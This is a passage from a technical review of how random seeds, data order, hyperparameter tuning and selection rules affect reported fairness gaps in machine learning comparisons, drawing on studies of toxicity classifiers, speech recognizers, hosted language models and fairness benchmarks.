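Any algorithm whose predictions lie between 0 and 1 can meet this standard if researchers average enough models, each trained with its own seed on a random part of the data. For one test case and ε = δ = 0.1, 320 models are enough even in the worst case. But averaging takes a lot of computation, and the fairness of the averaged classifier may differ from that of a single model.

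### Early evidence from toxic comment classifiers

In *Your fairness may vary*, Baldini, Wei and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned (further trained) 14 pretrained language models to recognize toxic comments. They used eleven seeds per model, and the seed set the batches and the initial weights of the last layers. The groups compared were comments that mention a sensitive topic, such as religion, and comments that don't.

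On HateXplain, a dataset of social media posts, the model DeBERTa-large had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on toxic and on harmless posts) of 0.79 to 0.80 with every seed, but its equalized odds gap for religion ranged from 0.11 to 0.30. In the main comparison, the gaps of all 14 models lay within about 0.15 of each other, so the seed alone could make DeBERTa-large one of the best or one of the worst models in the study. This is the most striking example Baldini and colleagues give, but several other models also had a spread of 0.15 or more.

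The seed mattered less on Jigsaw, a much larger dataset of comments on news articles. Changing the seed there moved the gap by up to 0.05, while the gap varied by 0.10 between models.

### Initial weights or data order

In *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023) asked which of the random choices matters most. They used the 195,665 Californians in ACSIncome, kept the same split throughout, and measured the average odds difference between men and women. Their network had one hidden layer of 64 units and trained for 300 epochs. They used separate seeds for the initial weights and the data order, and trained 50 networks in each of three conditions: varying both seeds, only the weight seed, or only the order seed.

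Changing only the data order produced as wide a range of gaps as changing both the data order and the initial weights. Changing only the initial weights produced a much narrower range. The team also followed the gap from epoch 100 to epoch 300, when accuracy was already stable. Networks that shared a data order had gaps that rose and fell together despite different initial weights, with an average correlation of 0.94. For networks that shared initial weights but not a data order, the correlation was 0.04. The pattern was the same for two other datasets and two other fairness measures, and for smaller batches, faster learning and a larger network. At a dropout rate of 30%, the correlations were 0.80 and 0.13. The experiment doesn't show how much dropout itself contributes, because the team's seeding gave every run the same dropout pattern.

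Predictions were least stable for women earning more than $50,000, the smallest of the four groups defined by sex and income. After epoch 100, the share of these women whose predicted class changed at least once was almost twice as large as in any other group.

The most recent batches have the most influence on a model's fairness gap. Ganesh and colleagues trained 1,000 saved models from different runs and epochs on the same batches in the same order, and within one epoch (1,070 batches) the models' gaps had moved close together. They then arranged an epoch so that its last batches held equal numbers of high-earning and low-earning women. This reduced the gap about as much as established mitigation methods did, without changing which rows the network saw. When the last batches held three low-earning women for every high-earning one, the gap became larger than the baseline's. A mitigation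 method that happens to change the order of the data could therefore get some of its gain from the order alone.

Data order may not always be the main source of variation. In Summers and Dinneen's image classifiers, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.23 points when only the initial weights varied and 0.25 when only the order did. They did not measure fairness, and they lowered the learning rate gradually toward the end of training, so the last batches could change the model little. Ganesh's team appears to have kept the rate constant, which would give the last batches more influence.

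### Can one run replace fifty?

If the latest batches largely determine the gap, each epoch of a long run resembles the end of a separate run. Ganesh and colleagues therefore propose measuring the gap after many epochs of one run and using its spread across epochs in place of its spread across runs. Using 50 epochs of one run instead of 50 runs would take a fiftieth of the computation.

They used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare the gaps at the end of 200 runs with the gaps at epochs 100 to 300 of a single run. The largest distance between the two cumulative distributions was 0.07 (p = 0.71), about what two samples from the same distribution would give. But with 200 values in each sample, the test detects a difference only if this distance exceeds 0.136. If the spread over runs were one and a half times as wide as the spread over epochs, the expected distance would be only about 0.10,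 and the test would often miss the difference.

The proposal also depends on how the network trains. If the learning rate falls to nearly zero, the models from the last epochs are almost identical, so their spread would be far too small. The method is also of no use when training lasts only one epoch, as is common when researchers fine-tune large models, whose repeated runs need the most compute. Baldini and colleagues trained for one to three epochs. The method seems reasonable for small networks with a constant learning rate, provided a few complete runs confirm it.

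### The seed against a design choice in speech recognition

In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, a large study from September 2026, the seed affected fairness more than the level of audio compression did. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) fine-tuned a speech recognizer in which one component compresses the audio into tokens and a language model then processes them. They trained it at five compression levels, from 168 down to 63 tokens per ten seconds of speech, and used six seeds at the middle level. Every run started from the same published weights, so the seed could act only through data order and dropout.

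Their measure is based on the word error rate, roughly the share of words the system gets wrong. The normalized gap is the highest group's error rate minus the lowest group's, divided by the overall rate. To separate the effect of the seed from that of compression, they used nine runs, one for each combination of three seeds and three compression levels. The total variation is the sum of the squared distances of the nine gaps from their mean. It divides into a part due to differences between the seeds' averages, a part due to differences between the compression levels' averages, and a remainder.

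| Gap between groups defined by | Share due to seed | Share due to compression |
|---|---|---|
| Ethnicity | 85.3% | 8.3% |
| Accent | 91.0% | 1.1% |
| Gender | 9.4% | 87.5% |
| Age | 4.9% | 90.8% |

If the nine results were pure noise, the seed and compression would each account for 25% on average. The seed's 85.3% for ethnicity is therefore high, and means that the same seed moved the gap in the same direction at all three compression levels. This fits the finding of Ganesh's team that data order has a consistent effect. It is also a reason to give competing methods the same data orders. Setting the same seed may not do that, because a method that draws one extra random number before the shuffle gets a different order.

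Ginjala and colleagues report a p-value of 0.009 for ethnicity from shuffling the seed labels within each compression level. Nine runs allow only 36 distinct arrangements, which makes the lowest possible p-value 1/36, or 0.028, so the test probably included more runs. The choice of measure also favored a large effect, because the team had decided in advance to keep ethnicity as the main result only if the standard deviation over seeds was at least 1.5 times the standard deviation over compression levels. The seed mattered little for gender and age.

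Ordinary validation would not have revealed the problem, because the six seeds' word error rates were within 0.04 points of each other on read speech like that in the training data. On Common Voice, which has more varied recordings, they were up to 8.57 points apart, and the seed with the lowest error rate on familiar speech had the highest. For Black speakers, the group with the most errors, the six runs spanned 4.68 points, while the 95% bootstrap interval for a single run was 1.76 points wide. The standard deviation due to training was roughly 1.8 points, compared with 0.45 due to sampling error.

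With dropout switched off, 78% of the standard deviation for ethnicity remained, so the order of the training data probably causes most of the variation. Rounding differences may also contribute, because the team did not force deterministic operations.

The effect was weaker with a larger and more varied training set. The seed produced the larger standard deviation in 23 of 30 combinations of group and measure with 460 hours of training speech, but in only 6 with 960 hours of more varied speech. For the ethnicity gap, the ratio of the two standard deviations fell from 2.82 to 1.08. The standard deviation over seeds had grown by 37% between 100 and 460 hours, so the amount of data alone doesn't explain the drop.

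### The 2.77 rule and the seed budget

Suppose a paper compares one run of a new method with one run of the baseline, and the gap of each varies over seeds with standard deviation σ. The variances of two independent runs add, so the difference between them has a standard deviation of √(σ² + σ²) = √2 σ. If the methods are equally fair on average, 95% of differences will be smaller than 1.96 times that:

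smallest convincing difference = 1.96 × √2 × σ ≈ 2.77σ

For the ethnicity gap in the 460-hour system, the standard deviation across seeds (σ) is 0.108, so two single runs have to differ by more than 2.77σ, or 0.30, to exceed the difference that seed variation alone would usually produce. With m runs per method, the threshold for the difference in means falls to 2.77σ/√m, which is 0.13 for five seeds.

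The rule also applies to the toxic comment classifiers. Eleven normally distributed values span 3.2 standard deviations on average, so DeBERTa-large's range of 0.19 implies a σ of about 0.06. Under the rule, two single runs would have to differ by about 0.17, which is more than the spread between all 14 models on that dataset.

A threshold shows only which differences chance could explain. To plan a study, researchers also need enough runs to find a true difference d. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% level, the standard formula for the number of seeds per method is:

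m = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²/d² ≈ 15.7 × σ²/d²

This calculation reproduces the seed budget of Ginjala and colleagues. They also measured the ratio of the highest group error rate to the lowest. For ethnicity, this ratio had a σ of 0.278, so detecting a difference of 0.5 takes five seeds. For accent, σ was 1.219, and detecting the same difference takes 94. For an ordinary fairness gap with a σ of 2 points, detecting a 4-point improvement takes four seeds, a 2-point improvement takes 16, and a 1-point improvement takes 63.

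All of this depends on σ, which is hard to estimate from a few runs. With six runs, the 95% interval for σ extends from about 0.6 to 2.5 times the estimate, so the threshold of 0.30 could be anywhere from 0.19 to 0.74. Ginjala and colleagues consider their budget accurate only to an order of magnitude. They also advise against using a σ from another study, because σ differed even between their own two training sets. The rule covers only training variance, so a difference that passes it may still be due to the choice of test rows.

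### Hosted language models

Users of a hosted language model can't retrain it and often can't set a seed. Generating an answer adds randomness to whatever came from training. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice of each word is. At zero, the model should always choose the most likely word.

Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFairBench*, tested four models on invented profiles of job applicants, loan applicants and patients. Each profile came in six versions that differed only in the name, which suggested a race and gender. The software they used to reach the three hosted models offered no control over seed or temperature, so they repeated requests and counted how often the score was the same.

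| Model | Same score on an identical request | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, run locally at temperature zero | 97.3% | 0.18 points |
| Fable, hosted | 55.6% | 1.77 points |
| Sonnet, hosted | 45.1% | 2.34 points |
| Haiku, hosted | 34.8% | 3.45 points |

Even at temperature zero, the local model sometimes gave different answers to the same request. Morla and colleagues attribute this to rounding and to batching, in which several requests are processed together. A lower temperature would therefore reduce the noise, but researchers would still have to measure it by repeating requests.

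Noise also has to be measured in the same way as the fairness gap. Six random values usually spread further than two. For normally distributed noise, the expected range is 2.53 standard deviations for six values and 1.13 for two, a ratio of about 2.25. In an earlier draft, the team compared the spread between the highest and lowest of six groups with the difference between two identical requests. The spread was 2.4 times as large, which they took as evidence of discrimination, although a ratio of about 2.25 would be expected even if names had no effect. When the spread was instead compared with that of six values differing only by noise, the number of test conditions above the noise level fell from 32 of 40 to 10. Most of those 10 involved a model that varied too little for the ratio to mean much.

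For future studies, the team recommends 36 profiles with three identical requests for each version. At least two requests are needed to estimate the noise.

### Separating the split from the training run

A researcher who trains her own models can measure the variation from both the split and training by using a separate seed for each. She makes several splits and trains several models on each. In this invented example with three splits and three training seeds, the entries are fairness gaps in percentage points.

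| | Training seed 1 | Training seed 2 | Training seed 3 | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split 1 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Split 2 | 9 | 10 | 14 | 11 | 7 |
| Split 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 7 | 4 |

Only training differs within a row, so the average of the row variances, (4 + 7 + 4)/3 = 5, estimates the training variance. The row means vary because of the splits, but their variance also includes a third of the training variance, since each mean averages three runs. The variance of the row means is 7, which leaves 7 − 5/3 ≈ 5.3 for the splits. The standard deviations are thus about 2.2 points from training and 2.3 from the splits. If one seed had controlled both, the researcher would have seen only the combined standard deviation of 3.2 points.

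The columns are less informative because runs with the same training seed have little in common across splits. They start from the same initial weights, but the same shuffle puts different people in each batch. To separate the effects of initial weights and data order, she can keep one split and use a separate seed for each, as Ganesh's team did. She should also turn on deterministic operations, or rounding will add variation to every run.

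The standard error formula for a gap can further divide the variance between splits. If the formula gives a standard error of 2 points, differences in test rows account for a variance of 4 out of the 5.3, and differences in training rows account for the remaining 1.3.

Nine runs on three splits help separate the variation due to the split from the variation due to the seed, but nine runs on nine different splits estimate a method's average gap more precisely. In the example, the standard error of the mean is about 1.5 points with three splits and would be about 1.1 with nine. The true values are somewhat higher in both cases because the splits share rows. A researcher with limited computing time can measure the two sources of variation once, on one method, and then use a different split for every run in the main comparison.

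## Grid search: how settings are chosen, and for which methods

The calculations for splits and seeds used fixed hyperparameters. In practice researchers choose them, usually separately for each split, and on a small dataset the choice can change the reported gap as much as a mitigation method does.

### Grid search on one split

For one model and one split, grid search works as follows.

1. List the values to try for each hyperparameter and form every combination. For a decision tree, two splitting criteria, three depths, four minimum leaf sizes and three minimum sizes for splitting a node give 2 × 3 × 4 × 3 = 72 settings.
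2. Train one model per setting on the training data.
3. Calculate each model's accuracy and fairness gap on the validation data.
4. Choose one setting by a rule fixed in advance.
5. Measure the chosen model once on the test data and report the result.

On small datasets, researchers often replace the single validation part with cross-validation inside the training data. They train five or ten models for each setting, one per fold, then retrain a model with the chosen setting on all the training data before step 5. For a mitigation method, the control parameter adds another dimension to the grid.

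Researchers repeat steps 2 to 5 for every new split. If they chose the settings on the first split and kept them for the other nine, people whose data had been used to choose the settings would appear in later test sets. The chosen settings may differ between splits, so the mean over splits describes a method together with its tuning procedure.

*Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) instead tunes on additional datasets created for that purpose, because searching on the training sets themselves would evaluate the gap many times on the same data. It then uses the same settings for every training set of the same size. This approach also saves computation, but it requires spare data, which German Credit doesn't have.

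### The number of training runs

Suppose a researcher combines the 72 tree settings with ten values of a control parameter, giving each mitigation method 720 settings. Testing five methods on ten splits takes 36,000 training runs, and testing the ordinary tree's 72 settings on the same splits takes another 720. Five-fold cross-validation multiplies the total by five, to about 184,000.

Published grids can be just as large. For exponentiated gradient, *Fair Decision Rules for Binary Classification* (2021) combined 20 tree depths with 30 values of the bound ε and used ten-fold cross-validation, for a total of 6,000 runs on one training set. Each run trains the base model repeatedly. When Cruz and Hardt used gradient boosting as the base model, exponentiated gradient took about ten times as long to fit as gradient boosting alone.

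Many researchers therefore try only part of the grid. Cruz and Hardt drew 50 settings at random for each method and still trained 11,000 models across all their experiments. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026) compared mitigation methods on seven image datasets. It used Bayesian search, which picks the next setting based on the results so far, and allowed 100 to 200 settings for each method on each dataset. The whole comparison took about 1.1 years of computing time on a single graphics processor.

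A smaller grid should keep the hyperparameters that matter most. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, the optimizer (the algorithm that updates a network's weights) usually mattered more than batch size or network size. It caused the largest variation in 23 of 35 combinations of dataset and measure. But values that work well on one dataset may work poorly on another. *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices* (2026) found no evidence that any hyperparameter choice is fair or unfair in all cases.

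### Choosing a setting when there are two goals

If accuracy is the only goal, the best setting is the one with the highest validation accuracy. If there is a second goal, the researcher has to decide how to trade one against the other before choosing a best setting. *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints* (2018) points out that the right trade-off may depend on the problem. The table shows seven invented settings of a single method and the rule that selects each.

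| Setting | Validation accuracy | Validation gap | Rule that leads to this setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 14 points | Highest accuracy |
| 2 | 81% | 8 points | Weighted sum, 0.8 on accuracy |
| 3 | 79% | 5 points | Highest accuracy with a gap of at most 5 points |
| 4 | 78% | 7 points | None |
| 5 | 77% | 2 points | Weighted sum, equal weights |
| 6 | 74% | 1 point | Lowest gap among settings above 90% of the best accuracy |
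| 7 | 70% | 0 points | Lowest gap |

Choosing by accuracy alone leads to setting 1. Accuracy alone is an odd criterion for a mitigation method, because it tends to select values of the control parameter that do little mitigation. Choosing by the gap alone is worse, since a classifier that approves everyone has a gap of zero.

Donini, Oneto and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical Risk Minimization Under Fairness Constraints*, proposed a two-step rule. The researcher finds the highest validation accuracy and shortlists every setting above 90% of it, then picks the shortlisted setting with the lowest gap. Here the limit is 0.9 × 82% = 73.8%, which leads to setting 6. The 90% limit is loose enough to admit a classifier that approves everyone. On German Credit, their most accurate model got 74% of cases right, so the limit would be about 67%. Approving everyone would be right about 70% of the time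 and have a gap of zero, so the rule would choose it. The gaps they report on that dataset are well above zero, so this can't have happened regularly, but the rule doesn't prevent it. *Hyper-parameter Tuning for Fair Classification without Sensitive Attribute Access* (2023) instead lets the user set lower and upper limits on accuracy and takes the lowest gap between them.

A weighted sum turns the two goals into one score:

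score = w × accuracy − (1 − w) × gap

With w = 0.5, as in *A Bandit-Based Algorithm for Fairness-Aware Hyperparameter Optimization* (2020), one point of accuracy counts as much as one point of the gap, and the search selects setting 5. *Exploring the impact of fairness-aware criteria in AutoML* (Simões and Correia, 2026) puts a weight of 0.8 on predictive performance. In the table, a point of accuracy then counts as much as four points of the gap, and the search selects setting 2.

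With a cap, the researcher picks the most accurate setting whose fairness gap is below the cap. This suits a lender who has to meet a fixed standard, but a model that just meets the cap on validation data will often exceed it on test data. *Fair Decision Rules for Binary Classification* repeats the choice at every level of fairness, which gives a curve of accuracy against fairness instead of one model.

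Researchers can also avoid the choice by reporting the whole Pareto front, which here means every setting except 4, since setting 3 is better on both counts. They often draw the front from test results, according to *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints*. Some settings then get onto the front only because of chance variation in the test data. This matters with 200 test rows from German Credit, but hardly at all with the 320,000 from ACSIncome. Researchers can avoid the problem by choosing the front on validation data and then plotting those models' test results.

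All seven rows belong to the same method. If researchers tuned a baseline for accuracy and a new method by the two-step rule, they could report gaps of 14 points and 1 point for two identical methods.

### What the selection rule changes in real experiments

Donini and colleagues guarded against this by tuning their baseline, a support vector machine, first for accuracy and then by the two-step rule. They compared both versions with their own method, which adds a fairness constraint to the same model. The table gives equal opportunity gaps for the linear models, which did not use group membership as an input. Arrhythmia is a medical dataset, and Drug is a survey of drug use.

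| Dataset | Baseline tuned for accuracy | Same baseline, two-step rule | New method, two-step rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 16 points | 11 points | 6 points |
| COMPAS | 13 points | 12 points | 7 points |
| Adult | 10 points | 9 points | 1 point |
| Arrhythmia | 11 points | 10 points | 5 points |
| Drug | 25 points | 25 points | 10 points |

On German Credit, the rule alone accounts for half of the apparent 10-point gain, although the standard deviation of the middle figure is also 10 points. On the other four datasets, the rule accounts for a point or less, so most of the method's advantage there comes from something else. Few comparisons let a reader separate the rule's effect from the rest of the gain.

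Tan and colleagues compared rules for choosing settings on image data, measuring the gap as the difference in accuracy between groups. Their preferred rule is to start with a well-tuned ordinary model, then choose the mitigated model with the smallest gap among those that are more accurate than it for both groups. They applied this rule to GroupDRO, a method that gives more weight during training to the group with the larger error. On FairFace, a dataset of faces, the gap was 0.6 points under this rule and 1.6 points when they chose by overall accuracy. On UTKFace, another face dataset, the gap was slightly larger under the fairness rule (2.4 against 2.2 points). A setting with a small gap on validation data may have a larger one on test data.

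### Selection error

Suppose a researcher tries 20 settings that all have a true gap of 15 points. The validation data add an error with a standard deviation of 4 points, about the sampling error of an equal opportunity gap on 400 rows of German Credit. The measured gaps scatter around 15, and the lowest of 20 normally distributed values lies on average 1.87 standard deviations below their mean:

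expected lowest gap = 15 − 1.87 × 4 ≈ 7.5 points

The chosen model's expected gap on a fresh test set is still 15 points. The search seems to have halved the gap only because chance errors in one sample made this model's gap look smaller. This selection error grows as the researcher tries more settings.

| Settings tried | Expected lowest gap on the data used for choosing |
|---|---|
| 1 | 15.0 points |
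| 5 | 10.3 points |
| 20 | 7.5 points |
| 100 | 5.0 points |
| 200 | 4.0 points |

These figures are a worst case because they assume that the errors of different settings are independent. All the models are evaluated on the same validation sample. If that sample happens to contain many women whose repayment is easy to predict, all the gaps may shrink together, and this shared error doesn't affect which setting is chosen. If the errors have a correlation of 0.75, the lowest of 20 gaps averages about 11.3 points instead of 7.5. Searching neighboring values of one control parameter should therefore produce less selection error than searching very different models.

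For each method and dataset, Tan and colleagues recorded whether the chosen model improved on the ordinary one for both groups, for one group at the other's expense, or for neither. The validation and test data gave the same result in only 49 of about 90 cases. Deep Feature Reweighting, which retrains just the last layer of a network, improved accuracy for both groups on all seven datasets in validation but on two in the test. Selection error tends to make results look better in validation than in the test, though noise in the test data would have changed some results even without it.

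### Tuning on the test data

If the researcher in the example has no validation part and chooses the setting with the best test result, the paper will report a gap of 7.5 points. Re-running the same code will give the same figure, as it would with a lucky seed, and only new data will show that the gap is 15.

The harm from choosing settings on the test data depends on what is being chosen. *Explainable post-training bias mitigation with distribution-based fairness metrics* (2025) splits its data 50/50 into training and test sets, with no validation set. It tries 100 random settings of a gradient boosting model and keeps the one with the lowest prediction error on the test set, provided the error on the training set is similar. This makes the model look somewhat more accurate than it is. But the search ignores the fairness gap, and every mitigation method starts from the same model, so no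 method gains an obvious advantage. Choosing each method's control parameter by its fairness gap on the test data would be far more harmful.

Test data can also influence a model through data preparation. If a researcher fills in missing incomes with the average of the whole dataset before splitting it, the training rows contain information about the test rows. Rescaling a column by its overall mean and standard deviation before the split has the same effect.

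### Unequal search budgets

Researchers often know their own method best and try more settings for it. Suppose they try 100 settings for the new method and five for the baseline, and all 105 have a true gap of 15 points. If they use the test data to choose the setting with the smallest gap, the predicted gaps in the earlier table are 5.0 points for the new method and 10.3 for the baseline, so the new method appears to be 5.3 points fairer. If they choose on separate validation data instead, the predicted test gap is 15 points for both.

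In practice some settings are fairer than others, and then a clean test set doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the true gaps of the settings vary around 15 points with a standard deviation of 3, and the independent validation error still has a standard deviation of 4. The measured gaps then have a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5, and on average 9/25 of any measured advantage is real. The best of five settings will have a gap of about 9.2 points on validation data and 12.9 on test data. For the best of 100, the gaps will be about 2.5 and 10.5. The model chosen from 100 settings is therefore fairer by 2.4 points on test data, but this gain comes from the longer search, and the baseline would have done as well with 100 tries.

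The usual remedy is to try the same number of settings for every method, as Cruz and Hardt did. This still favors slow methods by allowing them more computing time. Fifty runs of exponentiated gradient use about ten times as much as 50 runs of its base model. Cruz and Hardt noticed that some mitigation methods were more accurate on test data than ordinary gradient boosting, and suggested this extra computation as one reason. Equal computing time would instead put slow methods at a disadvantage, since it might allow only a handful of settings for one with several hyperparameters. A paper can at least report both the number of settings tried and the computing time used for each method.

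### FairPrep's audit of an earlier comparison

Schelter, He and colleagues (2019), in *FairPrep*, examined the published code of Friedler and colleagues, who had found large variation between splits. The code evaluated every candidate setting on the test set and returned the best result. For the repair level in Feldman's method, that meant 21 candidates, about as many as in the example above. Neighboring repair levels give similar models, so the selection error was probably well below 7.5 points, but it favored the tuned versions of the mitigation methods.

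The audit also found that Friedler's team had tuned the mitigation methods but left the base models under the preprocessing methods at their default settings. The code set no seed for the splits, so other researchers couldn't recreate them. Schelter and colleagues could not reproduce the original results directly, though they saw similar variation in their own runs with default settings.

Their software, FairPrep, makes the first mistake hard to repeat. It trains the candidate models on the training data, evaluates them on the validation data, and picks one using a function the user supplies. It applies the chosen model to the test data only after that, and the user's code never accesses the test data. FairPrep also uses only the training data to learn how to scale values and fill in missing ones.

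One experiment on German Credit measured how tuning affects the variation in results across random splits, with 70% of the rows for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing. The base models were logistic regression and decision trees, each run with default settings and with settings chosen by five-fold cross-validation, from 12 candidates for logistic regression and 72 for trees. Combining these with preprocessing and postprocessing methods and 16 seeds gave 1,344 runs. In many of the combinations, the tuned version was more accurate and its fairness results varied less from split to split.

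The paper's abstract concludes that the high variability in earlier studies is "often an artifact" of missing tuning, but the results section says only that it "might be" one. The weaker wording fits the evidence better, because tuning can't change how many people are in the test set. With 200 test rows, the sampling error of the equal opportunity gap is still about 5.6 points. If the gap varied by 9 points with default settings, the models would account for √(9² − 5.6²) ≈ 7 points, and even tuning that removed all of that would leave 5.6.

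Some of the reduction may not reflect more stable training either, because sampling error also shrinks when a model approves nearly all deserving applicants. This can't be ruled out from the published plots, which show differences and ratios between groups, not the rates themselves. For logistic regression, the default version may also have been unusually erratic, because FairPrep trains it by stochastic gradient descent, which can stop far from the best solution if the step size is wrong. Standard solvers reliably converge.

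The experiment also used a different dataset from Adult, where Friedler's team had plotted the spread and the variation was most puzzling. Sampling error is much smaller on Adult, so unstable models could account for a larger share of the variation there. Schelter and colleagues did use Adult to study missing values, but they tuned every model, so their paper doesn't compare tuned and untuned models on that dataset. Their experiment is good evidence for tuning base models, but weaker evidence that missing tuning was the main cause of the variation Friedler's team saw.

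### Studies that use default settings

Many comparisons still do no tuning. *Cascaded Debiasing* (Ghai, Mishra and Mueller, 2022) tested nine mitigation methods and 50 combinations of them on four datasets, all with the default settings of a public toolkit. It used three random 70/30 splits and no validation set. Tan and colleagues criticize two later benchmarks, FFB for lacking systematic tuning and ABCFair for using fixed settings.

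A researcher who runs each method only at its default setting makes no selection error and gives every method the same number of tries. But the default value of a control parameter is just a point on the trade-off curve that a software developer picked, and a method with a mild default will look weak. This affects the main finding of Ghai and colleagues, that combining several methods makes a classifier fairer and less accurate on the whole. Turning up the control parameter of one method can have the same effect, so an experiment that uses only defaults can't show whether the combination offers a better trade-off or is just a stronger intervention.

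### Automated search for fair models

Other researchers have automated the search and made fairness one of its goals. Programs in this field, called fairness-aware AutoML (automated machine learning), build in the same selection rules. Simões and Correia report that Perrone and co-workers had earlier added a limit on unfairness to a Bayesian search, and that Schmucker and co-workers had optimized accuracy and several fairness measures as separate goals. *FairRF* (2026) also treats fairness and predictive performance as separate goals, using an evolutionary algorithm, and compares the result with 26 baselines.

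Simões and Correia's own program uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and alters the best candidates, to choose the rows and columns of the training data, the model and its hyperparameters. They ran it with and without fairness in the score, giving each search 30 minutes, on 30 seeds and five folds. Across three datasets, adding fairness to the score improved the fairness measures by 14.5% on average and reduced the performance measures by 9.4%.

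The equal time limits make this a fair comparison of two searches, but the gain is hard to interpret. On a dataset of credit card customers, the equalized odds gap fell by 26%, from 0.91 to 0.68, while the overall true positive rate fell by 29%, from 0.37 to 0.26. If a classifier finds 29% fewer true positives in every group, the differences between the groups' true positive rates also shrink by 29%, and no group is better off. Simões and Correia included the true positive rate in the score to stop the search from reaching fairness by predicting the negative class for everyone. Even with a weight of 0.8 on performance, the search still seems to have moved toward predicting the negative class more often.

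A tuning program also needs a baseline that uses the same selection rule, so that any gain over it can be attributed to the search. *A Bandit-Based Algorithm for Fairness-Aware Hyperparameter Optimization* introduces Fairband, which tests many settings briefly and gives more computing time to those that score well on accuracy and fairness together. The paper compares it with, among other methods, random search in which the final model is chosen by the same score, with accuracy and fairness weighted equally.

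## How tuning and the underlying model change which method ranks first

Researchers who compare many methods must choose the training settings and base model for each one. The largest comparisons differ in these choices and in which method ranks first.

### The Fair Fairness Benchmark

Han, Chi and colleagues (2023) built the Fair Fairness Benchmark (*FFB*) to try to compare in-processing methods for neural networks fairly, by testing them all under the same conditions. They ran 45,079 experiments on 14 datasets, ten tabular and four of face images.

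Most of the methods add a penalty to the training loss. DiffDP penalizes the difference between the groups' average scores, and DiffEOpp and DiffEOdd do the same for equal opportunity and equalized odds. PRemover is Kamishima's penalty, which Friedler and colleagues had also tested. AdvDebias trains a second network to predict a person's group from the first network's outputs, and trains the first to prevent this. LAFTR applies a similar idea to an intermediate representation of the data.

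HSIC, short for Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, measures how strongly a model's outputs depend on group membership. For a batch of n rows, it compares every pair of rows twice:

HSIC = 1/(n − 1)² × Σᵢ Σⱼ K̃ᵢⱼ Lᵢⱼ

K̃ᵢⱼ is the similarity of the model's outputs for people i and j, after subtracting the similarity matrix's row and column averages, and Lᵢⱼ is the similarity of their groups. The sum is large if people with similar outputs tend to belong to the same group. Training minimizes the ordinary prediction error plus λ times this sum, where λ is the control parameter.

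On tabular data, all methods used a network with two hidden layers of 256 units, the Adam optimizer and 150 training steps. The paper gives the initial learning rate as both 0.001 and 0.01, but later users of the code list 0.01. Batches held 32 rows for German Credit and COMPAS, 1,024 for Adult and 4,096 for the large census datasets. Only the control parameter's range varied by method, with 15 values between 50 and 1,000 for HSIC and 14 between 0.2 and 4 for DiffDP. The team split the data into training and test sets, with no validation set.

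Han and colleagues combined the datasets by dividing each result by that of an ordinary network on the same data and plotting them all together. HSIC had the best trade-off between fairness and accuracy overall, though it did less well on images. The results for AdvDebias were scattered, with no clear relation between its control parameter and its fairness.

The team also advises against several popular datasets because an ordinary network shows almost no fairness gap on them, or a very unstable one. On ACSMobility, a census task about whether people have moved house, the demographic parity gap was below 0.2 points. Fairness methods can hardly reduce a gap that small, so their ranking on such a dataset is mostly noise.

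### HSIC under other training settings

Ganesh, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Different Horses for Different Courses*, reused the benchmark's code to test how much its ranking depended on the common settings. They ran the same seven methods on seven tabular datasets, with three values of each control parameter and several seeds. For each dataset they tried seven combinations of batch size, learning rate and network architecture. On Adult, for example, they used batches of 128, 1,024 or 4,096 rows, learning rates of 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1, and networks with one, two or four hidden layers.

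HSIC again had the best trade-off on Adult under the benchmark's own settings. Under other settings, PRemover and DiffDP did as well or better. With the largest batches and the highest learning rate, most of the methods that had done well failed to converge, while AdvDebias and LAFTR, which had not stood out before, had good fairness scores.

HSIC also lost its lead on COMPAS and German Credit, even with the benchmark's settings. Ganesh and colleagues attribute this to the small batches. A batch of 32 rows contains 496 pairs, while a batch of 4,096 contains about 8.4 million. In German Credit, only about six of the 32 people would belong to the smaller age group, so the penalty is a very noisy estimate of dependence. Most of the benchmark's datasets are large, so this weakness was not visible in the pooled plot.

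LAFTR showed the opposite pattern, performing poorly on most datasets but competitively on COMPAS. The team suggests that LAFTR performs worse with many input columns and that COMPAS has the fewest. This explanation is doubtful because Han and colleagues list 405 inputs for COMPAS and only 101 for Adult.

### What a Pareto front hides

Ganesh and colleagues then pooled each method's runs over all settings, control parameters and seeds, and kept only the Pareto front. On almost every dataset, several methods had similar fronts. HSIC, PRemover and DiffDP did very well on Adult, and all seven methods were competitive on German Credit. They conclude that most methods perform about equally well once tuned.

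But a front shows only the best runs, so it favors methods whose results vary a lot. Suppose a stable method has an average gap of 8 points with a standard deviation of 1, and an erratic one has an average of 10 with a standard deviation of 3. Seven settings and three control values make 21 runs per seed. The lowest of 21 normally distributed values lies about 1.9 standard deviations below the mean, so the best run would have a gap of about 6.1 points for the stable method and 4.3 for the erratic one. The erratic method would look better on the front, although a lender who trained each method once would expect a larger gap from it.

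On German Credit, choosing the best of 21 runs could explain the whole result. In ten trials by Han and colleagues, an ordinary network had an average demographic parity gap of 12.2 points between age groups, with a standard deviation of 6.0. With the same spread, the best of 21 runs would have a gap of about 1 point without any mitigation. The finding that all seven methods are competitive there may only mean that any differences between them can't be detected on this dataset. The evidence from Adult is stronger because the standard deviation in Han and colleagues' trials was only 0.7 points.

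Where the fronts overlap, Ganesh and colleagues recommend choosing by other criteria, such as ambiguity, the share of people whose decision changes between models of similar accuracy. On ACSIncome, ambiguity was 0.26 for ordinary networks, 0.35 for DiffDP, 0.38 for HSIC and 0.75 for PRemover. A lender who retrained with PRemover could change its decisions about many more applicants than with the other methods, even if its fairness gap stayed the same.

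### Relaxed equalized odds

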